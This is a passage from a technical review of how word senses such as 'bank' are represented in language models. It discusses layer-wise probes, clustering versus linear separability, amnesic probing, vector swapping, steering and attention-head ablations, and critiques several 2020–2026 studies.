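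One result seems to contradict all of these. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered only partly, so the later layers did no better than the early ones. They argue that vectors in higher layers increasingly represent the whole sequence rather than the individual word.

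Another possible explanation is that Gemma's early layers scored well because they made the word easy to recognise, even if they distinguished its senses poorly. A single classifier covered all the words, so recognising the word already ruled out nearly all of the 1,000 senses. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that, across 25 models, linear classifiers identified the word well from early layers but less well from deeper ones, whereas they could identify its inflection, such as singular or plural, at every layer. Voita and Titov's control labels, which depend only on word identity, also became harder to extract in deeper layers of ELMo, with code lengths of 302, 515 and 717 kilobits at layers 0, 1 and 2. Training a separate classifier for each word would show whether this explanation is right.

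*Where meaning lives* (2026) compared ten models on aspects of word meaning such as emotion and concreteness, and found that the method of extracting vectors affected both how much a probe could recover and where in the model it did best. A comparison between BERT and Llama is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same sentences, extraction method and classifier. Even then, the layers should be compared by relative depth, since layer 8 is two thirds of the way through a 12-layer BERT but only a quarter through a 32-layer Llama.

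### Separable without being clustered

A classifier can score high at a layer even if the senses don't form separate groups there. Along the direction that best separates two equally common senses, the combined distribution dips in the middle only if the senses' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, a linear classifier is right 84% of the time, even though the combined distribution has a single peak.

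An algorithm without labels may miss even a clear gap between senses. Suppose that the averages for two senses are three standard deviations apart in one direction, and that topic varies in another direction with a standard deviation of 3. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres. Splitting by sense reduces it by about 2.4 and splitting by topic by about 5.7, so k-means splits by topic. A linear classifier with enough labels would still identify the sense correctly 93% of the time.

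*How does BERT capture semantics?* (Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher, 2020) tested both properties on BERT's last layer with SemCor's labels. For separability, they reduced the vectors to their main directions of variation and trained a linear classifier on the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is". Average accuracy was 74% with 10 directions and 89% with 100. They balanced the senses by repeating examples of the rarer one. If they did this before splitting the data into folds, the training set contained copies of some test examples, which would have raised both accuracies.

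For clustering, Yenicelik and colleagues used words such as "bank", "key" and "arms". With default settings, all five algorithms treated the vectors as one continuous mass. After an extensive search for better settings, the best algorithm reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.457, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the labels. For "arms", it put weapons in one cluster but split the body part into three clusters that differed in mood. One involved someone struggling with handcuffs, another a loving embrace, and the third a description of robotic arms. They conclude that senses occupy regions of the space that merge into one another, and that syntax and sentiment also shape those regions.

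Clustering has not become much more successful since then. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) tests it on data from SemCor that keeps the natural mix of words with one sense and words with several. The paper scores each occurrence by the share of its cluster that has the same sense (precision) and the share of its sense that is in its cluster (recall), then combines the averages into an F-score. Putting all occurrences of a word into a single cluster scored 74.4 on the test set. The best method without dictionary data, which clustered BERT vectors together with up to 150 extra sentences per word, scored 74.0. On the development set, GPT-4o scored 66.9 when asked to group the sentences itself, against 73.6 for the single cluster. Only methods that used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, did clearly better overall, scoring up to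 76.0 on the test set.

This baseline is hard to beat, partly because it is perfect for every word with one sense and does well when one sense dominates. For the 200 invented sentences, a single cluster has a precision of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ and a recall of 100%, which gives an F-score of 73%. Two clusters that correctly place 75% of each sense score only 65%, although they clearly reflect the senses. If they correctly place 90% of each sense, they score 83%. Clustering can therefore fail to beat the baseline even when the vectors contain a good deal of sense structure. Nair and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on labeled vectors from the same kind of model, and the probes did far better on SemCor than the most frequent sense.

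## Testing whether the model uses the sense information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes find information that a model doesn't need. They trained networks of a type older than transformers to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell the tense of new sentences from one such network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

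Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" that the researchers had inserted at random, with accuracy well above chance.

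In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property. They deleted the property from BERT's vectors and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words. To delete it, they trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier beat the majority baseline. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

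| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe easily found where a phrase starts, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues deleted it just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, deleting the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random deletion, so the information may have been slightly useful.

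The drop to 7.1% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it seems, because the deletion left only 30 of 768 directions. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random deletion lowered accuracy more than targeted deletion did. They then got much better evidence by deleting only the differences between the class averages, which took 41 directions. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random directions.

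### Three interventions on "bank"

To test whether a model uses the sense of "bank", a researcher needs an output that depends on it. Suppose a left-to-right model receives these two beginnings:

- He steered the boat to the bank, which was
- He carried the cheque to the bank, which was

The clue comes before "bank", which is in the same position in both sentences, and the researcher reads the model's prediction a few words later. A simple score is $q = \log P(\text{muddy}) - \log P(\text{closed})$. As an invented example, suppose $q$ is $+2$ for the boat sentence and $-3$ for the cheque sentence.

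The first intervention swaps vectors:

1. Run both sentences and save the vector at "bank" at a chosen layer.
2. Run the boat sentence again, but at that layer replace the vector at "bank" with the one from the cheque sentence.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read $q$ at "was".

If $q$ falls from $+2$ to $-1$, the swap has moved the prediction three fifths of the way to $-3$. Something in the vector therefore affects the output, but it may not be the sense, because the swap also transfers any traces of "cheque" and of the topic. If the sense is responsible, a vector from another river sentence, such as "He rowed the canoe to the bank", should change $q$ very little, and a vector from a sentence about fishing in which "bank" is financial should still push $q$ towards "closed".

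*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) describes swaps of this kind for pronouns, using pairs of sentences that differ in one context word. In the early layers, the effect was strongest at the context word, but from about layer 7 it was stronger at the position of the prediction. Swaps between sentences that differed only in a synonym had no significant effect.

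The second intervention removes a direction $w$ that a classifier found. If $c$ is the midpoint between the averages of the two senses, the new vector is

$$x' = x - \frac{(x - c)\cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Every "bank" now has the same neutral value along $w$. If the model uses this direction, the scores of the two sentences should move closer together. Subtracting twice as much reflects the vector across the boundary, so a river value becomes an equally strong financial one.

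The third intervention, often called steering, adds $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to the vector and varies $\alpha$. A sensible unit for $\alpha$ is the distance between the two averages along $w$. A score that shifts in the expected direction, and in the opposite direction when $\alpha$ is negative, would be evidence that the model uses the sense information. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effect varied greatly between examples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the two classes were well separated and the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. An average can hide variation between examples, so it helps to report how many sentences had scores that shifted as expected.

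Removal and steering both need a comparison with random directions. Deleting one random direction is too weak a control, because in 768 dimensions it removes on average only 1/768 of the variation and would hardly ever affect the model's predictions. A fairer control moves each vector in a random direction by the same distance as the real intervention. The researcher should also check a prediction unrelated to sense, such as whether the model still gives "was" a higher probability than "were" after "the bank, which". If that changes too, the intervention has probably damaged other information in the vector.

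*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures such damage with separately trained probes. Completeness is how far the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes others. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. Suppose an intervention is meant to make a river "bank" financial. If a separate probe then gives the financial sense a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the probability that a probe for singular and plural gives to "singular" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.9 = 0.78$.

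In tests on BERT, removing a property was far less reliable than switching it to its other value, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method with perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. But these measures still depend on probes, and a probe may use a different part of the vector from the one the model uses.

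### Why the naive Bayes direction can miss

Gaussian naive Bayes gives a single direction to remove only if the senses share their variances. Its weights are then the differences between the senses' averages, divided by those variances. These weights are good for telling the senses apart but can be poor for changing them.

In an example with two independent coordinates, the averages of the two senses are 4 apart on the first, with a standard deviation of 4, and 1 apart on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of $4/16 = 0.25$ and $1/0.25 = 4$. It therefore relies mostly on the second coordinate, although the senses are further apart on the first. Its direction is 72 degrees from the line joining the two averages.

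If the senses are equally common, the classifier is right 87% of the time. After the researcher deletes the classifier's direction, a new linear classifier is still right 69% of the time. If the researcher instead deletes the difference between the two senses' averages, the averages become equal and no linear classifier does better than chance. This is why Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed so few directions.

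Suppose the model's next layer uses only the first coordinate. Moving one unit along the naive Bayes direction changes that coordinate by 0.06, while moving one unit along the line between the averages changes it by 0.97. A researcher who tried only the naive Bayes direction would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the sense information.

The difference between averages is therefore the better first choice, but it includes everything that differs between the two groups of sentences. If most river sentences are about boats, removing it also removes some information about boats. The researcher can avoid this by computing the averages from sentences that pair each sense with every topic. If the researcher standardised the coordinates first, they must also multiply each coordinate of the displacement by that coordinate's original standard deviation before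 putting the displacement back into the model.

### Swapping vectors for ambiguous words

Scott and colleagues ran the most extensive swapping experiment on ambiguous words so far, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tested homonyms and words whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device. For each pair of sentences, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the word. They also applied the model's output matrix to the vectors at every layer, as if each layer were the last, and measured the KL divergence between the two next-word predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

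For the swaps, they replaced the word's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, then counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms, with ranges where the two swap directions gave different results. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model and measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
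|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama, distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, match after swap | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama, match after swap | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen, match after swap | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The predictions diverged most in the late layers, even though the distances shrank after the middle layers. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Words with drifted meanings gave similar results, with matches of 93 to 97% after late swaps. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine distance measures poorly, and that the swaps show these layers determine the output.

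The first conclusion is plausible, but the two measures could differ simply because KL divergence depends on how large the scores for the possible next words are, and cosine distance does not. Suppose there are only two possible words, with scores of (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in the other, which gives a KL divergence of 0.46. Multiplying all the scores by five raises it to 4.9 but leaves the cosine distance unchanged. If the model's scores were scaled up in its last layers, the divergence would therefore rise without any further separation between the senses. Scott and colleagues trained no probes, so their results also don't show whether the sense becomes harder to decode.

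The late swaps are weaker evidence than they seem because of where the predictions were made. Scott and colleagues don't state the position outright, but it must have been the ambiguous word itself. In a left-to-right model, later positions don't use the last layer's vector for an earlier word, so swapping that vector could not have changed a later prediction. At the word itself, the model computes its next-word prediction from that vector alone, so replacing the vector replaces the prediction, whether or not the word is ambiguous. The setup therefore guarantees a match close to 100% in the last layers.

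The early layers' figures of 23 to 34% may show almost no effect. Scott and colleagues used only pairs whose most likely next words overlapped by less than 40% to begin with, so some of that overlap was probably there before the swap. The results from the middle layers are informative. By that point, the vector at the word already contains most of what determines the next word, even though the later layers can still attend to the original context.

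It is doubtful that this is the word's sense, because the selection favoured differences in grammar. Scott and colleagues kept a pair for the swaps only if the two predictions differed strongly. About fifty homonym pairs passed this filter for all three models, and roughly four in five of them differ in part of speech, as in "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". Most of the pairs that failed for every model, including those for "bark", "bat" and "ring", compare two nouns. The word after a noun usually differs from the word after a verb, so a swap could change the prediction by transferring grammar alone. Because of the filter, the percentages also don't describe ambiguous words in general.

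In most of the swap sentences, the deciding word comes before the ambiguous one, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". But in the paper's main example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the deciding word comes after "bank", so swapping would do nothing. Some of the distance measurements use sentences with the same problem, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs".

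Scott and colleagues also set the vectors at one layer to zero and measured how much of the distance between the two contexts disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance, and zeroing a late one removed about 5 to 11%. In Llama, the distance fell by only 4 to 14% whichever layer they zeroed, but the divergence between predictions fell by 95 to 100%. They found no clear architectural reason why Llama differed. Zeroing a vector deletes everything in it, including which word it was, so this experiment shows how much a model depends on a layer rather than on the sense information there.

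Finally, they checked whether word order could explain the distances by comparing the same word in sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these pairs and 0.55 for homonyms, and homonyms were further apart at every layer. Word order is therefore an unlikely explanation, but vocabulary or topic could still explain the distances, because the reordered sentences share nearly all their words and the homonym sentences share few. A better control would compare unambiguous words in sentences that differ as much as the homonym sentences do.

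The experiment would be more convincing if it used pairs of nouns, put the clue first, and read the prediction several words after the ambiguous word. The closest existing evidence that a model uses sense itself may be a neuron experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa. Disabling GPT-2's neurons for one sense of a word made the model worse at predicting text with that sense but hardly affected its predictions for text with the other sense.

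### Attention heads that bring in the clue

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that move information from a context word to the ambiguous word it clarifies. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own query and key matrices. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from a word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They studied two small left-to-right models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, at many points during training.

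The measure was how well the distances between a word's vectors predict people's ratings of how related the word's uses are. Distances in the 14M model explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and distances in the 410M model explained 52%. In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 stood out because their attention to the deciding word rose during training as this measure improved. One of them gave that word 76% of its attention on average.

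A head can attend strongly to the deciding word just because of its position, since in these sentences that word always comes directly before the noun. To test this, Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". The head with 76% now attended mainly to "of", so it had largely been attending to the previous word. The other head still attended to "friendly". When a verb rather than an adjective determined the meaning, the 14M model relied on almost entirely different heads, but some heads in the 410M model attended to the deciding word in all these variants.

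They then disabled the heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero, so that attention no longer depended on the words. They compared the resulting drop in score with the drop from disabling other heads in the same layer. In the 14M model, the drop was larger for these heads by about a fifth of the intact model's score. In the 410M model, the extra drop averaged 0.1 percentage points of explained variation across layers, and there was none at the best layer.

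For the 14M model, this is good evidence that particular heads help to create the difference between senses in the vectors. It doesn't show that the model uses that difference, because the experiment measured the fit with human ratings, not the model's predictions. The heads may not be specific to ambiguity. Rivière and Trott point out that the heads might do the same for an unambiguous phrase such as "marinated pork".

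### When an intervention has no effect

Rivière and Trott suggest that several of the 410M model's 384 heads do overlapping work, so the tiny effect in that model probably doesn't mean that its heads do nothing. They also found that some heads mattered early in training and lost influence later, perhaps because other heads had taken over their work.

Backup routes are just as likely in the "bank" experiment. When the model predicts the word after "which was", it can attend to "bank" or directly to "boat". If either is enough, swapping the vector at only one of them changes nothing, while swapping both would reverse the prediction. Attention may also have copied the sense from "bank" to later words in a layer before the swap. A researcher should therefore swap vectors at several positions and layers together before concluding that the model doesn't use the sense at "bank".

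*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes prompts that gave familiar words new meanings, where the old meanings interfered with the answers. The researchers replaced vectors with those from a prompt that used a neutral word instead. In all five models, the most effective pair of positions to replace was the word in its definition and the same word in the later question. Also replacing the vectors at the new meaning removed nearly all the interference.

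A steering step can also be too small to affect the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, found regions in which a transformer's output hardly changes when a vector changes slightly, but the output changes sharply at the borders between these regions. Testing a range of step sizes guards against this problem, though a very large step may produce a vector unlike any the model normally computes. Its effect would then provide little evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the sense information.

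The result can also depend on which output is tested. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes on three models identified the direction of cause and effect with at least 94% accuracy, but the models often answered yes/no questions about it wrongly when the right answer contradicted common sense. When they had to choose between options A and B, their accuracy was close to 100%. Testing only the yes/no answers might have suggested that the models didn't use the information. Similarly, a swap for "bank" that leaves "muddy" and "closed" unchanged could still alter how the model translates the word.
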